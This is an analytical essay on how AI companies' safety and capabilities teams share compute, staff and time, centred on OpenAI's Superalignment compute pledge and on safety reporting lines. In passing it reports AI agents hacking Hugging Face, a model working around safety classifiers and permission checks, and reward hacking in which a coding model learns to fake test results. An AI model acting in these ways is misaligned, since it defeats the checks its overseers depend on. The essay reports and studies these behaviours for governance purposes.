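# Good-faith cooperation between safety and capabilities teams inside an AI company

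## What safety and capabilities teams do, and what they need from each other

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, divide their technical staff roughly by purpose. A capabilities team works mainly on making models more able, faster or cheaper. A safety team works mainly on finding, measuring and reducing the harm that models could do. This includes alignment research (getting models to behave as their developers intend and stay responsive to human oversight), tests for dangerous abilities, and safeguards such as filters that block certain requests. The teams work on the same models, share the same chips and release dates, and each control things the other needs.

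Good-faith cooperation between safety and capabilities teams means each team tells the other what it needs to know, gives its real reasons, and keeps its promises even when doing so is to its disadvantage. The way a model is developed shows how much the teams have to tell, explain and promise each other.

### One model from pretraining to release

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with the same weights (the learned numbers that determine what a model does) but different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the testing document published with them, covers most of the model's development up to release.

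Training began with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from large amounts of it. Anthropic used public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, and it filtered this material with classifiers. Pretraining belongs mostly to the capabilities team. The safety team can influence it mainly through the choice of data. If the safety team wants some kind of hazardous material left out, it has to ask before the run starts, because repeating the run would be expensive. It also needs snapshots, the copies of the model that Anthropic takes at various points during training, so that it can find warning signs while there is more time to act on them than there would be after training ends.

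Post-training came next and turned the text predictor into an assistant. Much of this work is now reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a grader has a flaw that lets poor work score well, the model learns to exploit it. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it is why the safety team has an interest in graders that capabilities staff write for other purposes.

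In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Soon afterwards, OpenAI saw early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have hacking abilities at the most serious level in the company's rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and held back its largest planned run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. It also widened its monitoring. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams together.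 If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This monitoring takes a good deal of compute, the processing capacity used to train, test and run models. OpenAI puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored (inference means running a model rather than updating its weights), so a workload that takes 1,000 chip-hours to run takes about 200 more to monitor. When the company moved its work into more secure environments, it gave safety and alignment workloads priority, while a significant number of Astra workloads stayed paused. Although this account is OpenAI's own, from a month when it had every reason to look careful, the delays it describes are the kind that burden a capabilities team.

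The teams can also fail each other by accident. Safety researchers read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts, for signs of trouble. This works only if training does not reward the model for reasoning that looks good. OpenAI's policy is to avoid grading chains of thought during RL, but in some runs its graders had access to them anyway. OpenAI found no clear loss in its ability to monitor the models, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with that analysis and adds that Anthropic had made the same mistake. A detail of a training run's setup can weaken a method the safety team relies on, and the safety team will not know unless somebody checks and tells it.

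Testing overlaps with training. Anthropic evaluated several snapshots of Mythos 5.1 and based its final judgement on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. For chemical and biological weapons, it had experts try to plan attacks with the model and rate how much it helped. A model that refuses to answer looks less dangerous in such a test than it is, so Anthropic took several scores from an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, a version without safeguards. A safety team can get such a version only from the people who run the training. Anthropic decided to treat the model as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons, but judged that it could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one.

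Some failures appear only when people use a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company gave a limited group of its staff a model built for long-running tasks and saw failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use likewise caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. At both companies, the people who use a new model for everyday work are also testing it, so the safety team depends on their reports and logs.

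The two teams handle a model's release under a safety framework, a company's published rules on which safeguards each dangerous capability requires. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company piloted such a policy that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve such policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of ability, including biological and chemical knowledge, and sets two levels of capability. A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before the company deploys it. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, which is why the evidence about Astra covered the training runs. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations,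 and the company's leadership decides. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting these rules.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in two versions. The general public got Fable 5.1, with blocks on hazardous biology and hacking, and vetted users got the version with looser blocks. Anthropic admits that the blocks will also stop some harmless requests, which makes the capabilities team's product less useful.

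### What each team holds

| Who controls it | What the other team needs | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities team | Compute | Evaluations, monitoring and alignment experiments run on the chips that training also uses |
| Capabilities team | Early access to models | A finding that arrives after the launch date is fixed can change little |
| Capabilities team | Engineering help | Someone who knows the training code has to produce special versions and record what the graders see |
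| Safety team | Evaluation results | Under a safety framework the company has to know what a model can do before it may release it |
| Safety team | Training methods | Better graders and training for honesty also make a more dependable product |
| Safety team | Reputation | Respected safety work helps the company to recruit, to sell and to deal with governments |

A capabilities team that gives up a few per cent of its compute will complain, since it could have moved slightly faster, but the loss rarely changes the outcome of its work. The same compute can determine whether a small safety team's research succeeds. In return, the safety team provides methods and test results that the company needs before it can release a model.

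The exchange between the teams is uneven in two ways. A safety team notices within days if its compute or access stops, but a capabilities lead cannot easily tell a thorough evaluation from a careless one. A company can also enjoy a reputation for safety without doing the work behind it, at least for a while, because outsiders see the publications and not the meetings. Critics call this safety-washing. It gives a company a motive to keep a safety team that it does not listen to, so the existence of a well-funded team is weak evidence of cooperation.

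### What good faith is, and what resembles it

Of the three conditions, disclosure is the most obviously necessary in the stages above, because the people who see snapshots, grader setups and odd behaviour in internal use have to pass them on to the people who can interpret them. Teams also need to give their real reasons, because a team can only answer an objection that somebody actually holds. And they need to keep promises even when doing so is hard, because keeping an easy promise shows nothing about the person who made it.

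None of this requires the two sides to agree about risk. Jacob Hilton's *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022), written while he worked there, describes capabilities researchers with a wide range of views. Some expected dangerous AI to be far off and doubted that work on the risk was useful yet; others supported such work but thought it was outside their expertise; some looked for ways to help. Hilton thought the disputes between OpenAI's leadership and its critics were largely empirical, and explained in the comments that he meant they differed in their predictions rather than their values. If he was right, people who share what they know should slowly converge. A commenter objected that the worst failures look fine early and go wrong later, so the decisive evidence may arrive too late to help. This is a serious objection, and a reason to settle in advance what each side will do while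 the evidence is missing.

A lack of conflict doesn't prove that the teams cooperate well either, because a safety team that has stopped asking for things gets along with everyone. In the same discussion, a former OpenAI employee recalled that plenty of safety-minded staff had pushed back on decisions to speed up, and connected this with many of the departures. Arguing openly was healthier than staying silent would have been, even though it did not keep those people at the company.

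Formal compliance is the hardest of the three to distinguish from good-faith cooperation because it leaves the same paperwork. Suppose a company's rules require a biology evaluation before release, and the capabilities team hands over the version of the model that refuses most biology questions. The evaluators run every test, the scores come out low, and nobody has broken a rule. A team acting in good faith would have told the evaluators that a helpful-only version existed. Vague standards leave more room for this kind of compliance. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the 2025 version as clearer than the old one but criticizes its sections on safeguards for setting no level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". The law can make some duties firmer. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sets out how the company's practices meet new requirements in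 California and the European Union, though its internal practices go further in places. But a law can hardly require a research lead to volunteer information that the evaluators did not know to ask for.

### Three test cases

A safety team might have all the compute it wants but no authority to delay anything. All three conditions hold if the executives told its members when they joined that they would fund the research but decide about releases themselves, and if they are truthful about coming models and about their reasons. The arrangement may still be dangerous, because executives can be honest with a team and give it too little power.

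A company that publishes a safety framework requiring sufficient safeguards before release is promising to delay release when safeguards fall short. It can keep that promise without giving the safety team a veto, as long as executives will delay a release on the strength of the team's evidence. If nobody in the company would ever delay one, the company intends to break its promise as soon as keeping it requires a sacrifice, and giving the safety team more compute doesn't make up for that.

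Now take a research lead who refuses a request and says truthfully why. The safety team wants 500 chips for two weeks, and the lead answers that a training run needs them because a competitor is about to launch. This is good faith, so long as he had not already promised the chips and is not sitting on results that bear on the request. The safety team can use the true answer. It can ask for 250 chips over four weeks, which comes to the same 168,000 chip-hours, or it can go to the chief executive and argue that the competitor's launch matters less than the experiment. Had he blamed maintenance on the cluster, the team would have waited for a repair that was never going to happen. (A lead who refuses everything, always truthfully, is honest, but by then there is no cooperation left to call good or bad.)

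The last case is a safety researcher who promises confidentiality to see the details of an unreleased model, then passes them to a journalist. She has broken the third condition, and being on the safety side doesn't change that. She may still have been right to leak. If the company was hiding a serious danger to the public, that could outweigh her promise, and the company may have failed at disclosure before she broke it. But then her defence is that something mattered more than good faith. The harm falls partly on her colleagues, because the capabilities team will now show them less. She could have avoided much of it by saying at the start what she would not keep confidential and whom she would tell.

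### People who do both kinds of work

The line between safety and capabilities teams is not sharp. Hilton estimated that OpenAI in 2022 had about 100 researchers on capabilities, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy, but he called the categories loose because people on different teams often worked together. The company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had recently begun to spend half his time on safety. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a post addressed mainly to capabilities researchers, disputes the common view that the two are separate or opposed and points to research that advanced both. Improving a grader so that a model stops faking its test results is safety work, and it also makes the model a better coding tool.

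The closeness of safety and capabilities researchers looks odd to outsiders, as if Exxon and Greenpeace were both beloved members of a "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties. Part of the explanation is historical. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote his doctoral thesis on superintelligence and was an early advocate of AI safety, and safety researchers who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic. Safety-minded people also have practical reasons to stay close. The companies give their safety teams money and the newest models. Open hostility might turn ordinary AI researchers against safety work. Shaming AI companies would slow the ones that respond to it and give the lead to others that care less. One objection is that anyone who believes that nobody yet knows how to align a very powerful AI, and that the best hope is to delay it, should not help build it.

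The comparison fails in one important respect. Unlike Greenpeace, which doesn't need an oil well to do its work, an alignment researcher needs a model, preferably the newest, and the people who have it are the people whose work she is supposed to check. Someone who does both jobs has conflicting aims, because she wants the training run to finish but is also supposed to look for reasons to stop it. The three conditions then apply to each task she does, whatever her job title, and colleagues who read her evaluation need to know that she also had a stake in the result.

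Hilton's account also calls for caution. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, reviewed a draft, although Hilton wrote that the views and the decision to publish were his own. Critics thought at the time that the post made OpenAI look safer than it was, and one of them parodied it with a similar post defending a tobacco company. A March 2026 note below the post, written in the first person as Hilton, withdraws many of the opinions and says that many of the claims no longer hold. It also warns that OpenAI and its leadership have a strong tendency to make misleading statements. This is one former insider's judgement, but it comes from someone who had publicly vouched for the same leaders, and it concerns disclosure, the condition on which the other two depend.

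## How to divide compute, staff and time

A company can buy more chips and hire more people, but it cannot buy serial time, the calendar time taken by steps that must happen one after another. A capabilities team that waits two weeks for a safety review cannot get those weeks back. Some safety researchers at AI companies think this difference gives the two teams a lot to trade.

### Why a delay costs more than lost compute

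On this view, capabilities staff hate it when a safety review delays their release. They mind much less if the safety team takes 5% of the compute, and even less if a team of alignment researchers works separately from them. So each side can offer things it doesn't much mind giving up. The company provides chips and salaries, and the safety team lets it have the publicity and perhaps a slightly better product.

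Suppose, for illustration, that research speed is proportional to compute raised to the power 0.4. Doubling compute would then make research only about 32% faster, because people still have to think, write code and wait for one result before planning the next experiment. A team that keeps a fraction f of its compute would need 100/f^0.4 days for a project that used to take 100 days. If the exponent were 1, speed would fall in proportion to compute.

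| What the capabilities team gives up (illustrative) | 100-day project, exponent 0.4 | 100-day project, exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of its compute | 102 days | 105 days |
| 20% of its compute | 109 days | 125 days |
| Two weeks for a review | 114 days | 114 days |

At an exponent of 0.4, the capabilities team would have to give up about 28% of its compute to lose as much time as the review takes. At an exponent of 1, it would have to give up about 12%. The exponent depends on the work. It is probably close to 1 for one big training run of fixed size, because a run on 5% fewer chips takes about 5% longer. It should be lower for a programme of small experiments, where people are often the bottleneck. Giving up 5% of compute therefore takes less time than the review at either exponent, but a company whose progress comes mainly from giant runs would lose less time to the review than to giving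 up 20%.

Moving compute from the capabilities team to the safety team speeds up safety research far more than it slows capabilities research, because the safety team starts with so little. If the safety team's share of the company's compute rises from 1% to 6%, the capabilities team's share falls from 99% to 94%. Assuming that both teams' research speed scales with compute to the power of 0.4, a safety project that used to take 100 days would take 49, and a capabilities project that used to take 100 days would take 102.

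A two-week review need not delay the release by two weeks, though. If the safety team can start on a snapshot ten days before training ends, the release slips by only four days, which is about what the capabilities team would lose (again at 0.4) by giving up 9% of its compute. Early access to models therefore helps the capabilities team too, by shortening the wait they resent most. A late launch needn't hold up research either, because the capabilities team can begin the next model while the safety team finishes testing this one. But sometimes the launch itself matters more, for instance when a competitor is about to release something similar.

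The same reasoning applies to staff. New safety researchers cost the company money but don't delay anyone, whereas borrowing the only engineer who understands the training code can delay a project. If a run stops for three days while she builds a special version of the model for the safety team, the project finishes three days late, which is worse for the capabilities team than losing 5% of its compute at the lower exponent. A safety team should therefore ask for its own engineers, even though they will need months to learn the code, and ask to borrow one only when nobody else can do the job.

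This argument concerns what the capabilities team minds losing. A safety team may well be short of chips and people as well as time.

### A trade or a shield

Critics reply that a safety team which never delays anything is safety-washing, there only for public relations. Some go further and claim that these companies bend or drop their safety policies once the policies conflict with building stronger models. They ask for an example of a company making a real sacrifice for safety that didn't also improve its reputation or its products.

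Defenders of the trade answer that both sides can gain without any delay, as long as each gives up something it values less than what it gets. If the research is good, the publicity it brings the company is a minor drawback. A company that only wanted publicity could get it more easily by using AI to cure diseases or help animals. If the research is useless, the safety team should stop doing it, whoever funds it. The bargain also doesn't require a safety researcher to say anything untrue in public. She can think the company is behaving badly, say so within reason, and still do good work there, though people who find that their colleagues easily sway them should work elsewhere.

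This seems right about research whose results somebody can use later. A better method for detecting deception is worth having even if the company that funded it would never have delayed a launch. But some findings require the company to wait. Suppose the safety team discovers a week before release that the model sometimes hides its mistakes, and nobody has a fix yet. More compute might help the team find one, but if they need to watch a month of internal use to see whether it works, more compute won't shorten that month. The critics are right about a company that will always give up compute but never time, because it has decided in advance to ignore some of what its safety team might find.

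OpenAI's two-week pause in RL training partly meets the demand for an example of real sacrifice, since it delayed training of the company's latest models. But OpenAI paused after the Hugging Face attack had become public, so the pause is weaker evidence of how the company would respond to a warning that only its own staff had seen.

The timing of the exchange also puts the safety team at a disadvantage. A company gets much of the reputational benefit on the day it announces a safety team and a big budget. The team gets its compute month by month afterwards, from people who already have what they wanted. A safety team that accepted compute in return for no longer asking for delays has very little to bargain with if the compute stops coming.

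### Whether safety work inside the companies does net harm

The trade assumes that safety research at these companies is worth having. Remmelt Ellen, in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, denies this for DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Ellen thinks safety researchers cannot catch up, because they are looking for general methods to contain AI models while other engineers keep making the models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world. In Ellen's view, safety research also helps those engineers. Techniques for inspecting and aligning models make it easier to turn them into products, and a report that a model could become dangerous in some way may inspire a colleague to build that ability.

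Ellen's other reasons concern the employer. Competition has pushed all three companies towards commercial work. DeepMind merged with Google Brain, OpenAI partnered with Microsoft, and Anthropic told investors it would build a model ten times more capable. Managers can order a safety researcher to do work she never signed up for, and she must obey or lose her job. Working long hours among people on similar pay harms her judgement. The company can also use her presence for safety-washing.

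*Several promising software engineers have asked me* makes a similar case and adds that the companies select strongly against research that doesn't support building bigger models. Its test for any company is whether the people there can notice that their efforts are failing and will then stop scaling until they understand more. It says that every major company fails this test and that new employees probably will too.

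80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice and lists jobs at the companies, disagreed with Ellen. A member of its staff replied that working at one of them, even outside safety, could be the best step for some readers. In its own, more cautious advice, the charity urged people to take enormous care before joining an organisation that might do great harm, and said whether to join would depend on the person and the role. Ellen objected that many people click straight through from the job advert without reading the advice.

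Another commenter argued that if a worried researcher turns the job down, the company will hire someone less skilled and less worried, and still advertise its commitment to safety almost as effectively. Beliefs inside an organisation tend to converge, the commenter said, so each person who argues persuasively that AI is dangerous shifts the whole group a little. The commenter even thought a worried engineer on the capabilities side might be more useful, because colleagues would find it harder to dismiss her as someone paid to worry. Ellen replied that the commenter was looking at one decision at a time, and that if the whole community that cares about AI safety refused these jobs and said why, the companies and the public would notice.

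If safety research couldn't catch up, that would count against most alignment research, including work done at universities, so the claim has little to do with who the employer is. The replacement argument works for one applicant choosing alone, but less well for an organisation that advises thousands, because such an organisation can change who is available to hire.

The argument that safety research speeds up capabilities deserves more attention from supporters of the trade, because the speedup can outweigh the delay from giving up compute. Giving the safety team 5% of compute lengthened the capabilities team's project from 100 days to 102. Suppose the safety team uses the chips to build better graders, which make that project 5% shorter. It then takes 97 days, and the next model arrives three days earlier than if the safety team had received nothing. The usual defence, that the work helped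 safety more than capabilities, isn't enough for someone who thinks some steps in alignment take years however many people work on them, because extra research of other kinds cannot make up for time lost on those steps. The chips will therefore do the most good in work with little use in products, such as tests for dangerous behaviour or attempts to break the company's own safeguards.

A company can't mislead people very badly about its safety team if its publicity says nothing false. When OpenAI made its largest promise to a safety team, it was hard for anyone, including the team, to tell what the company had said.

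### The Superalignment pledge

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would try to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team. OpenAI admitted in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it had no way to steer such a system or stop it from "going rogue", and gave itself four years to find one. The plan was to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one and then run it at scale, which would require vast amounts of compute.

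OpenAI promised compute but described the promise in two ways. At the top of its announcement, it said it was starting a new team and dedicating 20% of "the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it promised the 20% "over the next four years" to the problem of superintelligence alignment, called the team its chief bet on basic research, and said it expected many teams to contribute. The opening suggests that the compute was all for the team, but the later passage could mean that the team would get only part of it.

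Most people thought OpenAI had promised more compute than either version of the promise did. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #14* described the team as "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute", leaving out that the promise covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Leike later called the promise "a pretty effective retention tool".

The Superalignment team's compute came out of OpenAI's regular budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Six people familiar with the team told Jeremy Kahn of *Fortune* that it never received anything close to the promised amount (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, 2024). According to Kahn, researchers at OpenAI could also ask for "flex" compute for projects that came up between the quarterly meetings. OpenAI's leadership routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice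 president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

The team did publish some research, including experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas, and that nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might mean 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years with most of the compute arriving in the fourth.

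In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in *The New Yorker* that four people who worked on the team or closely with it estimated that it had only 1% to 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. Researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping the better hardware for work that made money, though the company disputes this. When Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. thezvi, who quotes these passages in *OpenAI #16*, finds her reply especially galling because OpenAI had come up with the promise itself and people had acted on it.

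People who knew the team disagree about when its trouble getting compute began. Five of Kahn's sources said that access got worse after the board crisis of November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then stopped coming to work. Without him, the team had nobody with enough influence to argue for its budget. Another source said that the team had struggled for compute from the start. If so, the company was already falling short of its pledge while one of the team's leaders was chief scientist and a board member, and the crisis can explain only part of the shortfall. In either case, a safety team should not need an influential ally to get what the company has publicly promised it.

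Sutskever left in May 2024 and Leike resigned within days. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for quite some time, until they reached a breaking point. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, quote his complaint that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for compute and found it harder and harder to do its research. OpenAI then disbanded the team, less than a year after forming it, and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other parts of the company.

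Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and said they wanted to test the models the company was developing much more closely, with less weight on theories about how to make future ones safe. That is a respectable view of how to spend a safety budget. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, also saw a possible case for moving the researchers into the main research organisation, while granting that critics had good reason to be sceptical. But neither argument explains why OpenAI refused the team's requests while the team still existed and the promise was still in effect.

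Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. The four people who spoke to *The New Yorker* may have been among them, so the two reports may not be fully independent. But Leike posted publicly under his own name, and his posts agree with both reports.

Two months later, five US senators wrote to Altman. Their first question in the *Letter to OpenAI* (2024), from the Office of Senator Schatz, was whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of "its computing resources" to AI safety research. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, answered that the company would continue to uphold its promise over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). He also claimed in his letter that OpenAI had always meant the compute for safety work across the company, not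 only for one team.

This seems to conflict with what Murati reportedly told Leike, because OpenAI could not have been keeping a commitment that had never been realistic. The two statements are consistent only if Murati meant a fifth of the compute for Leike's team and Kwon meant a much smaller amount for any safety work in the company, and the announcement was vague enough to allow both readings.

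### What the wording hid

The phrase "secured to date" limited the promise to compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, when AI companies were buying chips as fast as they could. Suppose a company has 10,000 identical chips in the first year and its fleet grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, reaching 156,250 in the fourth. The percentages below are shares of each year's fleet, and a chip-year is one chip running for a year.

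| Reading of the 20% | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total chip-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the whole fleet, every year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 50,750 |
| 20% of the 2023 stock, every year | 20% | 8% | 3.2% | 1.28% | 8,000 |
| 5% of the 2023 stock, every year | 5% | 2% | 0.8% | 0.32% | 2,000 |
| 2% of the 2023 stock for three years, then 14% | 2% | 0.8% | 0.32% | 0.9% | 2,000 |

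The most generous reading gives about 25 times as much compute as the least generous. If the safety team gets a steady 5% of the 2023 stock, its share of the fleet falls to 0.32% by the fourth year (5% divided by 2.5 three times), even though its compute hasn't been cut. A company could even give the team nothing for three years and still keep its whole promise by giving it 1.28% of the fleet in the fourth year.

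The reported 1% to 2% therefore did not clearly breach the wording. It is consistent with the reading in which most of the compute comes in the last year, and the four years do not end until July 2027. If all safety work in the company counts, monitoring OpenAI's agents might count too. OpenAI may well be able to say in 2027 that it kept its promise.

OpenAI would still have failed the team in 2023 and 2024 by delivering most of the compute late. The researchers needed to know how much compute was coming, and when, to decide which experiments to plan and whether to stay at the company. Experiments also build on one another, so a large delivery in the fourth year could not replace what they would have learned in the first. OpenAI could have told them that the compute would come late, or that other teams would share it. According to Kahn's source, it never did, so the arrangement fell short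 on disclosure even if the company eventually delivers all the compute.

### What a usable pledge must state

A company that pledges a percentage of its compute to the safety team has to specify what total the percentage applies to. The obvious choice is the compute the company uses in the current quarter, so that the safety team's compute grows with the company's. The company also has to specify which work counts towards the share. Otherwise it can count monitoring and product filters and leave alignment research with nothing. And it should weight chips by how much work they do. If half of a company's chips are new and each new chip does three times the work of an old one, then a safety team that gets 5% of the chips, all old, has only 2.5% of the computing power. This weighting matters given the complaint that the Superalignment team was on the worst cluster.

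A compute commitment should be measured over periods short enough for people to notice a shortfall and correct it. With a four-year total, a company can put off providing the compute until the executives who promised it have left. A quarterly minimum would prevent that, and it could fit the quarterly budgeting that OpenAI already had. The safety team also needs assurance beyond the current quarter, because it can't start a six-month experiment on chips it may lose after three months. The company could guarantee the minimum a year ahead and let the team carry over unused compute.

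A promise of compute to the safety team matters when there is a shortage, so the company has to say in advance who loses compute first. Imagine that it has 10,000 chips, the safety team has asked for 500, and everyone else wants 11,500. If the safety team's share is protected, it keeps all 500. If everyone takes the same proportional cut, it gets 417. If it gets only what the others leave, it gets none. "Flex" compute works roughly this last way for a team that executives rank below products, even when no rule requires it. Executives may occasionally need an exception, for example when a failing product threatens the company's income, but they should have to give the team the real reason and a date by which they will return the chips.

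Finally, somebody has to report what the team received, ideally whoever runs the cluster and can read the usage records. The report should go to the safety team and the board, not just to the executive who divides up the chips. The safety team should be able to add its own account, including any requests that managers refused. Without such a report, an answer like Kwon's can't be checked. He told the senators that OpenAI was upholding its commitment, but did not say how much compute it had used.

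Public figures are still scarce. The 1% to 2% that emerged in 2026 came from former colleagues speaking to journalists about a team that had closed two years before. OpenAI's figure for monitoring is more recent, but it is a ratio to the work being monitored, so it doesn't measure what share of the company's compute goes to safety or how many people work on it. Companies may have good reasons to hide from competitors how much compute they have. Publishing only the percentage that goes to safety would reveal much less, and an outside auditor could confirm it without publishing the total.

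A company might, for example, promise its alignment team at least 3% of the computing power the company uses each quarter, with the same mix of old and new chips as everyone else. The team would keep this share in a shortage unless the chief executive suspended it in writing, with reasons and an end date. The head of infrastructure would report the share the team received to the team and the board within two weeks of the quarter's end. If the company later wanted to spend the money differently, as Altman and Brockman wanted to, it would give a year's notice.

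Three per cent of the illustrative fleet above comes to about 7,600 chip-years over four years, nearly four times what the team would get from 5% of the 2023 stock each year. That share would lengthen the capabilities team's 100-day project by about one day if the exponent is 0.4, and by about three days if it is 1.

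## Whether safety staff should report to the head of research

When OpenAI's Superalignment team asked for more chips, the vice president of research relayed the refusals. The team was asking people who had other uses for the chips. A team's reporting line is the chain of managers through which its findings and requests reach the chief executive and the board. It determines who can turn the team down before anyone more senior has heard its case. It also affects how close the team is to the work it is supposed to check, and these two considerations often favor different reporting lines.

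### Four places to put safety staff

Suppose a capabilities team is training a coding model for release in six weeks. One of the team's graders gives full marks to any program that passes a set of tests. The model has learned to recognise the tests and print the expected answers, so its scores look excellent.

An independent safety team, one that doesn't report through the people whose work it reviews, will probably learn late about a training problem that inflates test scores. The capabilities researchers see the scores first and have no particular reason to question good results. The safety team finds out when it tests a snapshot, perhaps three weeks before release. Its head can then take the problem straight to the chief executive, and the head of research can argue with her but can't overrule her. When this arrangement fails, it is usually because the safety team doesn't know enough about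 the work. Capabilities staff come to treat the team as inspectors and tell them only what they ask about, and a team that doesn't know the training code may not know what to ask.

An integrated safety team reports to the executive who also runs capabilities research. Its members go to the same meetings as the people training the model, so they may notice the odd scores within days, and the executive can have the grader fixed that afternoon. He can also decide that the fix should wait for the next model. The danger is that, because both sides of the disagreement work for him, he can settle it in favour of the schedule without the chief executive ever hearing about it.

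A company can instead spread its safety specialists across the research teams, with each specialist reporting to the head of her team. She may well be the first to see a flaw in a grader, since she could have read the grader before the run began. But the head of her team can overrule her in a two-minute conversation, and he also writes her performance review. She has no other safety specialists nearby, so if one on another team notices a similar problem, the two may never compare notes. When a deadline approaches, both may be fixing ordinary bugs instead of doing safety work.

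If a company has no separate safety staff, the person who wrote the grader is the most likely to find the flaw. That person may be conscientious and find it, but also wants the good scores to be real, and nobody else has the job of questioning them or raising objections.

How many problems each arrangement catches depends on how many the safety staff notice and how many of those reach someone willing to delay a release. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this, using 100 problems that managers can't fix without a delay. The example leaves out problems a manager fixes on the spot, because it does little harm if the chief executive never hears of those.

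| Illustrative arrangement | Problems noticed | Problems that reach the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Independent team, one manager who passes on 90% | 50 | 45 |
| Integrated team, three managers who each pass on 80% | 80 | 41 |
| Integrated team, three managers who each pass on 90% | 80 | 58 |

The integrated team does better than the independent one once each manager passes on more than about 83% of the warnings. Disagreements about reporting lines may therefore come from disagreements about how much a safety team can see from outside, or about how research managers treat inconvenient warnings. People who trust the managers should prefer integration, while those who don't should be willing to give up a good deal of closeness to the research team so that warnings can bypass the managers.

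### OpenAI's merger of safety and research

On July 10, 2026, *Wired* reported that OpenAI had placed its safety teams under a research executive. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the teams would now report to Mia Glaese, who had been vice president of research and head of alignment. She took a new position as vice president of research and safety. In the memo, quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster than before and releasing them at much shorter intervals, so it had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before".

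That same week, Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff he was leaving. He had joined in 2021 as a safety analyst and had run safety systems since 2024. His work there covered alignment, reward systems based on written rules, and tests for dangerous capabilities, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. Saachi Jain, who had already led safety teams at OpenAI, took over as interim head and reports to Glaese. Engadget's headline, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, links Heidecke's exit to the merger, but neither Engadget nor PYMNTS quotes him giving a reason. His departure is therefore weak evidence about whether the merger was a good idea.

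The second reason Chen gave *Wired* was that he wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

The complaint about release cycles is a good one. A two-week safety review takes up 8% of a six-month cycle but a third of a six-week cycle. If the safety team waits until a model is finished, it will either hold up every release or rush its work. This was already a problem under the old structure. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, though a spokesperson suggested this was not a very fair description. Starting work on each model earlier would ease the pressure.

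But this is an argument for involving safety staff early, which doesn't require them to report to a research executive. A company lawyer can sit with a product team all week and still report to the general counsel. The merger adds a single boss for both groups, who can settle their disputes quickly. That is useful when they disagree about which of two tests to run first, but critics of integration worry about quick settlements when the dispute is over whether to miss a launch date.

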